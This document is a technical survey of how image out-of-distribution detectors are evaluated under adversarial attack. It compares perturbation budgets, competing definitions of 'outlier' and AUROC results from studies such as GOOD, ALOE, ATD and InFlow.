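- **Generated images.** A list of 64 numbers goes into a generator trained on the outlier dataset, and no particular image serves as a starting point.

These spaces have many separate peaks, and a search that only ever climbs can get stuck on a low one. Yoon and colleagues therefore sample from a distribution that favours high scores. If a high score means "looks normal", it is

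$$p(z)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(s(g(z))/T\big)$$

where *g*(*z*) is the altered or generated image and *T* is now a temperature, which they set to 1. The search proposes a small random change to *z* and always accepts it if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount *d*, it accepts the change with probability *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>. They rescale the scores to a standard deviation of one on normal images, so the search accepts a drop of 1 about 37% of the time and a drop of 3 about 5% of the time. After 2,000 steps it returns the highest-scoring image it has visited. The method needs the detector's score but no gradients.

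The table shows AUROC with images of house numbers as the outliers. CSI learns features by comparing transformed copies of normal images and uses no sample outliers.

| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel changes up to 0.01 | Position and shape | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
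| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

GOOD and ACET, which train against small pixel changes, did noticeably worse when the search could move and rotate the house numbers. CSI's AUROC, by contrast, fell to 0.630 under pixel changes but stayed above 0.9 under the simple transformations, probably because CSI had trained on similar ones.

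Comparisons with the pixel column need care because Yoon and colleagues used a gradient-free attack there, which they expected to be weaker than a gradient-based one. ATOM scored 0.992 in that column, but a retrained version did far worse under Meinke and colleagues' stronger attacks at the same budget. ATOM's lower scores in the other columns are therefore poor evidence that those attacks threaten it more than small pixel changes do.

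The last column also measures something different. For position and colour, each search finds the worst version of one house number, so AUROC reflects how many outliers an attacker could disguise. For generated images, all 5,000 searches explore the same space, and perfect searches would all return the same picture. A low AUROC then means that the space contains some very convincing outliers, even if they are rare.

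Yoon and colleagues also report where the most normal-looking outlier ranks among 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For CEDA, the simpler variant of ACET, the search found a generated house number that scored as more normal than all 10,000. Unaltered house numbers can also pass as normal. Even for CSI, the most resistant detector, the most normal-looking one scored as more normal than nearly 1,800 of the CIFAR-10 images. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images would let it through, and the same is true of every other detector they tested. An attacker who can choose any house number from the test set therefore doesn't need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and they think evaluations should give it more weight.

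To keep the images outliers, Yoon and colleagues use transformations that should not change what an image shows, and they set the ranges by hand. For example, the search can rotate a 32×32 image by up to 45 degrees and shift it by up to 10 pixels. The third space uses a generator trained only on outliers. The search sometimes made this generator produce noise, and they kept those images because noise isn't a CIFAR-10 class either. That is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their aim of testing natural variation.

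### Reasons for keeping a distance limit

Sehwag and colleagues used a small limit on changes in most of their experiments. One of their two reasons is that the attacker may need to preserve the content of the outlier. Their example is an attack on Clarifai, a commercial service that flags objectionable images, in which the attacker wants to swamp the human moderators with harmless pictures that the software has flagged. Sehwag and colleagues took 30 images of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the service had rated safe. With about 3,000 queries on average, they got the service to assign the images to categories such as "explicit" or "drugs". If the changes had made a picture explicit, the service would have been right to flag it.

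This is a good reason to require attackers to preserve an image's content, but it doesn't justify a tight limit on pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image by one pixel is usually a large change by the standard distance measures, yet hardly anyone would notice it. A picture of a shoe also remains harmless if the attacker repaints the background. The argument doesn't apply to noise, which has no content to preserve. Sehwag and colleagues accept that an attacker could drop the limit for noise and would succeed more often.

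Researchers who favor a small limit also want to measure how densely successful attacks lie around ordinary outliers, which requires a measure of distance. If nearly every outlier has an accepted image within 8/255 of it, the detector's failures are widespread, whereas a search using a generator might have found only an isolated failure. A pixel limit is also easy for other laboratories to reproduce, while Hu and Pang's results varied considerably between their two generators. These are good reasons to report results under a small limit, but they do not show that an attacker would stay within it, so a detector that passes such a test may still fail against larger changes.

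### Keeping the search among outliers

Simply removing the limit doesn't work, because the search could then return a real stop sign, which even a perfect detector would accept. An evaluator instead has to define a set *S* that contains only outliers, and look for

$$\max_{x'\in S}\;s(x')$$

A mask defines *S* by location. It suits physical attacks, because someone with paint can completely change part of an object but cannot adjust the whole scene by 8/255. It is also easy to apply and leaves the rest of the object unchanged. However, choosing its size poses the same problem as choosing epsilon. A small mask rules out many realistic attacks, while one that covers the whole disc lets the attacker paint a stop sign on it.

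*S* can be defined as everything a generator can produce, which allows large changes and needs no starting image. Whether these images are really outliers depends on the generator's training data. House numbers and faces are different enough from CIFAR-10 to be fairly safe, but a generator trained on CIFAR-100 could produce a pickup truck that looks like one of CIFAR-10's trucks. *S* also covers only one kind of outlier, and Yoon and colleagues concede that even a perfect result would not guarantee that a detector can recognise all other kinds.

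The most direct way to check an attack's result is to ask people, since the attack should produce something a person would not take for a normal input. But the 5,000 searches that Yoon and colleagues ran against a detector in each space together visit up to 10 million images, so people could realistically judge only the final ones. If a search ends on an image that looks like a normal input, such as a convincing truck, the evaluator has to discard it and may never learn about a slightly lower-scoring image that was an outlier. An automatic judge would be faster, but Gilmer and colleagues note that some of the best measures of whether two images have the same content are neural networks, and so may be open to the same kind of attack.

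These methods can be combined, with a mask or a generator keeping the search in roughly the right area and people checking the images it returns. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest testing on families of changes that the defender did not train on. CSI's results show why this is useful. It did well on rotated and recoloured house numbers, which resembled its training transformations, but its AUROC on generated celebrity faces was 0.484.

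## Whether a perturbed outlier is still an outlier

An outlier attack exposes a mistake only if the altered mailbox is still an outlier, and an inlier attack only if the altered stop sign is still a normal input. Most researchers assume both conditions hold when the changes are small. But they use "outlier" in at least four senses, and whether the altered stop sign is an outlier depends on which sense is used.

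### Four meanings of "outlier"

Going by the field's name, an outlier is an input drawn from a different distribution than the training data. This definition depends on how the input was produced, so it suits a collection of pictures better than a single one. In a related sense, an outlier is an input where the training distribution has low density, meaning it rarely produces similar inputs.

Other researchers call an input an outlier if its true label is not among the classifier's classes. Finally, one can let people judge whether any of the classes fits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalises this idea with a labelling oracle. The oracle is in effect an ideal human judge, who gives every possible image either one of the classes or a "garbage" label, written ⊥.

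| Meaning of "outlier" | Slightly altered mailbox | Slightly altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from a different distribution | Outlier | Outlier |
| Low density under the training distribution | Outlier | Probably an outlier, depending on how one estimates density |
| True label not among the classes | Outlier | Normal |
| People judge that no class fits | Outlier, unless it now looks like a sign | Normal, unless nobody can read it any more |

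The last two senses in the table usually agree. One exception is a handwritten letter "l", whose label is not among a digit classifier's classes, though most people would read it as a 1. Another is a stop sign under heavy noise, which keeps its label in the test set even if nobody can recognize it.

A change that nobody can see may still take an image out of the training distribution. Suppose a fixed camera photographs the same stop sign many times, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 affects each of the 3,072 pixel values. We can score each photograph by dividing every pixel value's deviation from its average by 2/255, squaring the results and adding them up. An ordinary photograph scores about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by 1/255, half the noise's standard deviation, the score rises by about 768, or almost ten standard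 deviations. By this measure the altered photograph is an extreme outlier, but so is an unaltered photograph from a camera with 12% more noise.

The density of real images is unknown, and estimates of it can be badly wrong. *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) trained a standard normalizing flow, a network that learns an explicit density, on photographs of celebrity faces. The flow assigned higher likelihoods to images from other datasets than to faces.

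The altered mailbox is an outlier in all four senses as long as it doesn't look like a sign, so the one-sided threat model works under any of them. The two-sided model doesn't work under the strict distributional sense, because the altered stop sign has left the training distribution and the detector is right to reject it. The formula for worst-case detection error would count these correct rejections as false alarms. Treating inlier attacks as attacks therefore requires a sense of "outlier" based on labels or human judgement.

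Tramèr and colleagues take this approach for classifiers. They assume the training distribution covers only some of the images that people can label, and note that adversarial examples might never occur in natural data. A robust classifier should still agree with the oracle on those images.

### The assumption that small changes preserve membership

Chen and colleagues define Ω(*x*) as the set of changes that preserve the semantic label of *x*. They infer that *x* and its altered version have the same "distributional membership", meaning that either both are normal or both are outliers.

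The inference fails if taken literally. A photograph of a stop sign in thick fog still shows a stop sign, but it comes from a different distribution if the training photographs were all taken in sunshine. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, which introduces new classes, from covariate shift, such as fog or an adversarial perturbation, which changes how the known classes look. The inference does hold if "membership" means having a label on the classifier's list, which is the most sensible reading.

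A bigger problem is that nobody can compute Ω(*x*), so in their experiments Chen and colleagues replace it with the set of all changes of up to epsilon per pixel value. Changes in Ω(*x*) preserve the label by definition, but whether changes in the replacement set do has to be tested, and the result may vary with epsilon and the dataset.

The formula takes the worst change in the set, so a single change that turns an outlier into an inlier counts as an error. Suppose that for 10 of 100 mailboxes, some image within the budget looks like a road sign. A perfect detector would accept those ten images, giving 10% missed outliers and an average error of 5% that no improvement to the detector could remove.

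The assumption that a perturbed outlier is still an outlier is hard to doubt for an ordinary photograph at 1/255, the main budget in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level will not turn a mailbox into a stop sign. But other researchers have made the same assumption at budgets of 8/255 for photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits, where it needs checking.

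Karunanayake and colleagues go further and build the assumption into their definition of a robust detector. The detector must accept *x* + δ if the starting image *x* is normal and reject it otherwise. An altered image therefore keeps the original's label, whatever it now shows. This makes evaluation easier because the test set's labels can be reused, but those labels are reliable only if the perturbation budget is too small to turn a normal image into an outlier or an outlier into a normal image.

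### Why detectors cannot settle the question

Rejection rates are poor evidence of whether an altered image is an outlier. Chen and colleagues support their assumption by noting that detectors seldom rejected CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the classifier. But in their CIFAR-100 results, with thresholds that again reject 5% of unaltered images, five of the nine detectors rejected fewer altered images than unaltered ones. Rejection rates for altered images ranged from 0.06%, for the softmax detector, to 8%. If a lower rejection rate meant that images were more normal, the attack would have made these images more normal than the originals. More likely, it made the classifier very confident in a wrong label, and a softmax detector accepts images that the classifier labels confidently. The same reasoning would also imply that an attacked house number becomes a CIFAR-10 object whenever a detector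 accepts it.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test of the same kind in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They attacked several classifiers and gave the altered images to 16 detectors that work on already trained networks. The table shows some of their results for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The AUROC scores count the attacked images as the outliers.

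| Detector | Attacked with PGD | Attacked with a single gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.529 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.733 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.684 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.705 |
| ODIN | 0.009 | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 |

The Mahalanobis score ranked nearly every PGD-attacked photograph below the unaltered ones, while the energy score ranked nearly every one above them. With the single-step attack, the Mahalanobis score did little better than chance and the energy score did fairly well. Neither attack changed the objects in the photographs. A detector's score depends on which feature of the network it measures and how the attack disturbed that feature, so it can't establish whether an image is an outlier.

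(Lorenz and colleagues report identical figures for a smaller ResNet on a 200-class version of ImageNet and for a Swin-T on the full dataset. This is probably a copying error in one of the two, but it doesn't affect the ResNet-50 results.)

### The case for rejecting attacked normal inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attacked normal input is out of distribution even though it still belongs to its original class. The classifier has learned only an approximation of that class from a limited number of examples, and the attacker looks for members of the class that this approximation leaves out. They reason that the classifier would label attacked inputs correctly if those inputs followed the learned distribution.

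The last step does not strictly follow, because classifiers also misclassify some unaltered test images. The conclusion is still plausible, since they misclassify few of those images and almost all attacked ones. So on this account, an attacked stop sign is both a stop sign and an outlier, which is consistent because "outlier" is used here in its distributional sense.

To test the idea, Grosse and colleagues compared batches of inputs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two batches' average values for any function in a given family. They resampled the data to find how large a difference chance would produce. For most combinations of attack and dataset, 50 attacked inputs were enough for the test to detect the difference in all 200 repetitions. One attack on a decision tree, which changed about one pixel of a handwritten digit, went undetected even with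 500 inputs.

Distances measured on handwritten digits show that a different distribution is not necessarily suspicious. Two batches of ordinary digits had a discrepancy of 0.105, which rose to 0.603 when a single-step attack with a budget of 0.275 altered one of them. Blurring the digits gave a larger discrepancy, 1.021, without any attacker.

A batch test is also of little use to a car that has to react to one sign. Grosse and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier with an extra class for attacked inputs, which made up a third of the training data. The classifier assigned 99.9% of digits attacked with a budget of 0.3 to the new class. It assigned 84% to that class when the attack changed fewer pixels by larger amounts. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. They acknowledge in a footnote that later work defeated the method with stronger attacks.

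Kumar and colleagues want detectors to reject even more. They say a robust detector should flag new classes, attacked normal inputs, and normal inputs with visible corruptions that leave the meaning intact. By this standard, their own detector, InFlow, did very well on CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, frost or snow, or with changed brightness or contrast. It separated them from the training photographs with an AUROC of 1.0, even at the mildest setting. This would be a serious fault in a road-sign system, because a car that rejected every stop sign in light fog would have to use its fallback for much of the winter.

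InFlow was also tested on attacked screenshots from three Atari games. For perturbations between 0.0008 and 0.005, AUROC was at least 0.97 for Breakout and at least 0.88 for Enduro, but at most 0.65 for RoadRunner. InFlow uses the same discrepancy statistic as Grosse and colleagues, computed on 50 test images at a time, so these figures measure how well it recognises a batch in which every image has been altered. The attack targeted the program playing the game and was not designed to evade InFlow.

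Kumar and colleagues do not keep to one meaning of "outlier". InFlow largely failed to separate CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, with an AUROC of 0.556. One of their explanations is that Tiny ImageNet includes all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so InFlow accepted familiar objects. But a detector that should accept a dog from another dataset because it is a dog should also accept a dog in fog. (The overlap can't explain the whole failure anyway, because most of Tiny ImageNet's classes are not in CIFAR-10.)

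Lorenz and colleagues' work has a similar tension. They adopt Chen and colleagues' definition, under which an attacked normal image remains normal, yet they judge all 16 detectors inadequate for failing to flag such images. They extend the definition by requiring that the attack change the network's attention map, which highlights the regions that most influenced its decision. But the map describes the classifier's behavior, and an attacked photograph of a dog still shows a dog. DeepFool, one of the attacks they used, also left the maps almost unchanged for many images while fooling the classifier every time.

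Much of this dispute goes away when the attacks are grouped by purpose. Grosse, Kumar, Lorenz and their colleagues all tested attacks meant to make a classifier or a game-playing program choose wrongly. Accepting such an input means acting on a bad output, which is a good reason to reject it whether or not it is an outlier. Chen and colleagues' inlier attacks are meant to get an input rejected, often a sign that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

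Grosse and colleagues' scoring fits this reading, since it counts an attacked input as a success for the defence if the classifier assigns it either to the outlier class or to its original class. An evaluation can score attacks on the classifier the same way and still count a forced rejection as an error, as long as "outlier" is not used to mean "input that the system will get wrong".

### Outliers that are hard to classify as outliers

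The mailbox is an easy case because nobody would mistake it for a road sign. Near-outliers are harder to judge, even before anyone alters them. The datasets make a CIFAR-100 pickup truck an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but a person choosing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes and "none of these" might well call it a truck. If a small change makes the detector accept the image, the detector has arguably moved closer to the human answer.

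Bitterwolf and colleagues encountered this problem when they used handwritten letters as outliers for a digit classifier. One of their GOOD networks separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.990. They note that a perfect score should not be expected because some letters, such as "i" and "l", look like digits even to people. Attacks on the letters with a perturbation budget of 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.538. Some of the altered letters may have looked like digits, in which case the detector was right to accept them, but only human labels could show how many.

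Some photographs contain both known and unknown objects. If a classifier has a class for stop signs but none for mailboxes, a picture of the two side by side is normal if a class only has to fit part of the picture, and an outlier if it has to describe all of it. Most test sets in this literature give each image a single label, which obscures this choice. For a car, it seems reasonable to treat the picture as normal, since only the stop sign matters. In that case, an attack that makes the detector accept the picture does harm only if the classifier also gets the sign wrong.

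Mistakes in the outlier data can also damage a defence during training. Bitterwolf and colleagues took their training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. They removed the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, but other pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, such as trucks, remained. The network was therefore trained to be confident about trucks in the normal data, but to have low confidence on trucks in the outlier data and on any image near them. The easiest way to meet the second objective was to become less confident about trucks in general.

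Their solution was to apply the worst-case penalty only to the outliers on which it was already lowest. In each batch, they sort the *M* outliers by this penalty, from smallest to largest, and minimise

$$\sum_{j\le qM}\mathcal{L}(x_j;\epsilon)\;+\;\sum_{j>qM}\mathcal{L}(x_j;0)$$

alongside the usual loss on normal images. The penalty $\mathcal{L}(x;\epsilon)$ grows with an upper bound on how far apart any two logits can get within epsilon of *x*, and $\mathcal{L}(x;0)$ applies to the unaltered outlier alone. With 128 outliers in a batch and *q* = 0.8, the worst-case penalty covers 102 of them, and the other 26 get the ordinary one.

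The table shows the effect on AUROC for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers and a budget of 0.01. No attack on the outliers within this budget can lower the AUROC below the "Guaranteed" value.

| Share of training outliers with the worst-case penalty | Unaltered outliers | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.896 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| 90% | 0.817 | 0.496 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.542 |

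Applying the worst-case penalty to 80% of the training outliers instead of 100% recovered most of the lost performance on unaltered outliers but weakened the guarantee. When the normal data were house numbers, which were clearly different from the training outliers, the penalty could cover all the outliers with hardly any loss in performance.

The exemption is a practical compromise and doesn't correct the labels. A stray truck among the outliers still counts as an outlier, and training still lowers the network's confidence in it. Pictures are exempted based on the network's own bounds, and nobody checks which ones they are. The exempt group therefore probably includes both real trucks and outliers that only look like trucks to the network, and an attacker would be especially interested in the latter.

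### Small changes that alter the true label

The best evidence that a pixel budget can fail to preserve labels comes from handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues tried to change which digit people see while staying within the budgets that researchers use to test classifiers. For each digit, their algorithm looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the alteration. They also altered some images by hand. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a label other than the original.

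| Largest change to any pixel value | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed label in this way. Each figure comes from about 100 images, so the exact rates are uncertain, but changes at a budget of 0.4 are clearly not harmless. The standard budget for digits is 0.3, which both ACET and GOOD used around outliers.

A correct robustness guarantee can force a model to make mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues took a classifier with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its answer. On the handmade images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The classifier was guaranteed to keep answering 3 even when a 3 had been changed into a 5. Similarly, a detector guaranteed to reject every image within some distance of a handwritten letter might have to reject some valid digits.

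But these results don't directly refute the claim that small changes preserve membership. A 3 changed into a 5 has a new label but is still a digit, so a digit detector should accept both. A detector's correct answer changes only when an outlier becomes a member of some class or a normal input stops fitting any class. Tramèr and colleagues start from normal digits and leave out changes that end in the garbage label, so they measured neither transition. Their results make it likely that outliers, especially letters, can become normal at 0.3, but don't show how often.

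*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) comes slightly closer, with a test in which people labelled 100 digits after an attack that limited the number of altered pixels. Under the same 70% rule, they agreed on a new digit for 48 images and on the original digit for 34, and reached no consensus on the other 18. Those 18 might have stopped looking like digits, which would make them outliers, or people might have been torn between, say, a 3 and an 8, which would not.

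For photographs, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) reports a small study that asked people about images that had fooled a very robust CIFAR-10 classifier under attacks with a budget of 8/255. It estimates that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images, which is enough to matter for a benchmark that counts every changed answer as an error. But this estimate again concerns the original label, not whether the image is an outlier, since a horse altered to look like a deer is still a normal CIFAR-10 image.

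They also cite earlier work which found that attacked images fool people more easily if the network under attack is robust. A plausible reason is that a robust network is fooled only when the image starts to resemble another class, while a fragile one can be fooled by patterns that mean nothing to people. The same presumably applies to detectors. If so, the assumption that attacked outliers remain outliers is safest for the weak detectors that fail at 1/255, and becomes less safe as detectors improve.

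Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a measure, images of the same class would always be closer to each other than to images of any other class, so one could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour among known examples.

### What a human labelling study would need to do

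A study could test whether small changes preserve membership in the human sense by asking people to label the changed images. It would have to start from normal inputs, obvious outliers and near-outliers. Participants would see one image at a time, without the original, and choose one of the classifier's classes, "none of these" or "can't tell". The last two options need to be separate to distinguish a clear picture of something outside the classes, such as a mailbox, from an unreadable smear. Participants should have no time limit, since Bartoldson and colleagues report that attacks on ordinary networks fool people only when they have to answer quickly.

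Unaltered images are needed for comparison. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows that some CIFAR-10 test images are mislabelled or hard to recognise even without perturbation. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected a distribution of human labels for every image in that test set in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, which would supply much of the baseline for normal inputs. Outliers would need a new baseline, because participants have to be offered the ten CIFAR-10 classes for images that may belong to none of them. Images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation would show whether any effect comes from the attack or only from the loss of image quality.

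The main result should be the share of images whose membership changes, reported separately from changes of label. An outlier changes membership if people chose "none of these" before the attack and agree on a class after it, and a normal input does if the reverse happens. If none of 300 attacked outliers became normal, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. With 100 images, the limit would be 3%.

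Papers report two kinds of result, and each needs its own set of altered images. To check a reported AUROC under attack, people should judge the images that the attack actually produced, preferably against both weak and robust detectors. A guarantee covers every image within the budget, so checking it requires a deliberate search for changes that would alter a person's answer. Tramèr and colleagues did this search by hand, and at a budget of 0.4 it succeeded more than twice as often as the automated one. A purely automated search could therefore make a budget look safer than it is.

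Such a study could show that a particular budget is safe for a particular pair of datasets, or how many recorded errors were correct decisions. It would not change the view of Grosse and colleagues, who already agree that an attacked stop sign is still a stop sign. Whether a system should reject that sign depends on whether the classifier would have labelled it correctly and on what the car does when it receives no label.

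## How large the allowed change should be

On CIFAR-10 alone, researchers have tested detectors with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 0.01 and 8/255, and a detector that withstands attacks at the smallest budget can fail completely at the largest. A common budget for handwritten digits is 0.3, about 76 times the smallest CIFAR-10 budget. Whether an altered outlier is still an outlier depends partly on the budget, yet few papers explain the choice in more than a sentence.

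### The budgets in use

All but one of the budgets in the table are L-infinity limits. RATIO, a training method from *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), limits the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its objective is otherwise the same as ALOE's, with attacks on both normal inputs and sample outliers.

| Work | Normal data | Budget | Inputs attacked | Reason given |
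|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (ALOE) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs | 1/255 | Both | Existing detectors fail even under a very small change |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues (GOOD) | Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Outliers | None |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues (GOOD) | House numbers | 0.03 | Outliers | None |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues (GOOD) | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Outliers | The changes are hardly visible |
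| Azizmalayeri and colleagues (ATD) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Each kind alone, then both | Commonly used, and the images look unchanged |
| *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (RATIO) | CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 0.5 | Both, in training | One possible choice, since the method allows others |

The 0.5 for RATIO is the L2 distance at which the paper reports classification accuracy under attack. It is hard to compare with the other budgets. An attacker who spreads this distance evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each one by 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, but could instead change a single pixel value by half its range. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

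Recent work has not settled how large the change should be. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) used 4/255 on ImageNet photographs, and Stoica and colleagues (2026) used the same limit on CIFAR-10.

The disagreement arises partly because budgets serve different purposes. A small budget can be enough to show that a detector is weak, because a detector that fails at 1/255 also fails at every larger budget. It is weak evidence that a defence works, though, since a defence that survives 1/255 may still fail at 2/255. Chen and colleagues use the same budget for both purposes in their main results. When they raise it in an appendix, attacking both normal inputs and outliers, ALOE's results on CIFAR-10 get worse quickly.

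| Budget | Outlier exposure: AUROC | ALOE: AUROC | ALOE: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.251 | 0.913 | 54% |
| 2/255 | 0.060 | 0.833 | 76% |
| 3/255 | 0.015 | 0.735 | 83% |
| 4/255 | 0.015 | 0.755 | 83% |

ALOE does slightly better at 4/255 than at 3/255. A fixed network shouldn't improve when the attacker can make larger changes, so ALOE was probably retrained for each budget. Traffic signs were again easier. At 4/255, ALOE still had an AUROC of 0.895 and an FPR95 of 16% on them, while outlier exposure accepted nearly every outlier.

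### Testing detectors at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that earlier researchers kept the allowed change small, or left normal inputs unchanged, to protect ordinary accuracy. They retrained the existing defences with an allowed change of 8/255 and tested each detector with no attack, with normal inputs attacked, with outliers attacked, and with both attacked. The outliers came from eight datasets: handwritten digits, Tiny ImageNet, three collections of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN), birds, flowers, and photographs of single objects. They ran PGD for 10 steps against the existing detectors and 100 steps against their own detector, ATD.

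The table shows average AUROC for CIFAR-10. The vision transformer is a large modern network with no defence. OpenGAN, which ATD builds on, is also undefended. HAT is a variant of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy, and OpenMax is a score that adjusts the class probabilities for inputs far from the training data.

| Detector | No attack | Normal inputs attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked | Both attacked at 4/255 |
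|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 | 0.318 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 | 0.373 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 | 0.633 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 | 0.883 |

All 26 of the older combinations of network and score did worse than chance when both kinds of input were attacked at 8/255, but seven did better than chance at 4/255. The claim that earlier defences are worse than guessing is therefore only partly correct at the smaller budget.

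ATD's figures look reliable. When both kinds of input were attacked, a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack lowered its AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688. ALOE's figures are less certain. When only normal inputs were attacked, its AUROC was 0.667 at 4/255 and 0.664 at 8/255, while most other defences lost much more when the budget doubled. The ten-step attack may not have found the worst changes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked that ten steps were enough for HAT and OSAD, but they don't report the same check for ALOE.

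The larger budget can't be assumed to have caused ALOE's whole drop from the 0.913 that Chen and colleagues published to 0.287, because the outlier datasets also changed. Three of their six were versions of LSUN and iSUN. In the later tests, these two collections made up only a quarter of the average, and they were by far the easiest for ALOE. With no attack, it scored 0.987 on LSUN and 0.746 on handwritten digits. With both kinds of input attacked, it scored 0.516 on LSUN and at most 0.228 on the six datasets other than LSUN and iSUN.

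The training also differed. Chen and colleagues, who designed ALOE, trained it at the small budgets they tested, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it at 8/255 and tested the same network at 4/255. At 4/255, the two papers report 0.755 and 0.373, respectively. Their results also differ on which version of ALOE is better at that budget. Chen and colleagues found that attacking the sample outliers during training helped, with 0.755 against 0.592 for unaltered outliers. In the later experiments, the version with unaltered outliers scored higher, with 0.514 against 0.373.

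### Whether 8/255 leaves the image unchanged

Azizmalayeri and colleagues justify the larger budget by saying that a change of 8/255 is imperceptible. Their evidence is an appendix figure that shows some normal images and outliers before and after an attack, with the detector's score above each. They describe the two versions as clearly similar, but they did not ask other people to compare them.

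HAT was a sensible choice of network to attack, because robust networks seem to force an attacker towards changes that are meaningful to people. But a handful of pictures cannot rule out a problem that affects one image in ten, which is roughly the rate that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Looking unchanged is also not quite the right test, because a viewer who sees the original next to the altered version already knows what the picture is supposed to show. The figure is decent evidence that most outliers are still outliers after an attack at 8/255, but it only weakly supports the claim that nearly all are.

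### Why attacking both sides needs twice the gap

Attacking both normal inputs and outliers effectively doubles the budget, as a short geometric argument shows. The distance between two images is defined as the largest difference in any pixel value, and the gap is the smallest distance between any normal input and any outlier.

Suppose the attacker can alter only outliers, by up to ε. If some outlier is within ε of a normal input, the attacker can turn it into an exact copy of that input, and no detector can tell the two apart. If every outlier is more than ε from every normal input, a perfect detector exists in principle. It rejects every image within ε of an outlier and accepts everything else.

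If the attacker can alter both normal inputs and outliers by up to ε, a perfect detector is possible only when every normal input is more than 2ε from every outlier. If a normal input and an outlier are closer than that, or exactly 2ε apart, the image halfway between them, pixel by pixel, is within ε of each, so the attacker can reach it from either one. The detector can give this image only one answer, which is wrong for one of the two starting points. When the gap is larger than 2ε, the detector can accept whatever is closer to the normal inputs than to the outliers. An altered normal input is at most ε from its original and more than ε from every outlier, so the detector accepts it. By the same reasoning, the detector rejects altered outliers.

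For example, suppose the inputs are plain grey patches. Normal patches have a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and outliers have a brightness of 112, so the gap is 12. The detector accepts any patch darker than its threshold.

| Attack | Range of normal patches | Range of outliers | Thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers only, by 8 | 100 | 104 to 120 | Between 100 and 104 |
| Normal patches only, by 8 | 92 to 108 | 112 | Between 108 and 112 |
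| Both, by 8 | 92 to 108 | 104 to 120 | None |
| Both, by 5 | 95 to 105 | 107 to 117 | Between 105 and 107 |
| Normal patches by 3, outliers by 8 | 97 to 103 | 104 to 120 | Between 103 and 104 |

If the brightness of both kinds of patch can change by up to 8, a patch with brightness 106 could have started as either kind. Limiting the change to less than 6 avoids this ambiguity.

The thresholds matter as much as the gap. One threshold perfectly handles an attack of 8 on outliers alone, and another perfectly handles an attack of 5 on both outliers and normal patches, but no single threshold handles both attacks. A detector built for the first would reject a normal patch that someone had brightened to 105. A detector that withstands a large change to outliers alone may therefore still fail against a smaller change to both kinds of patch.

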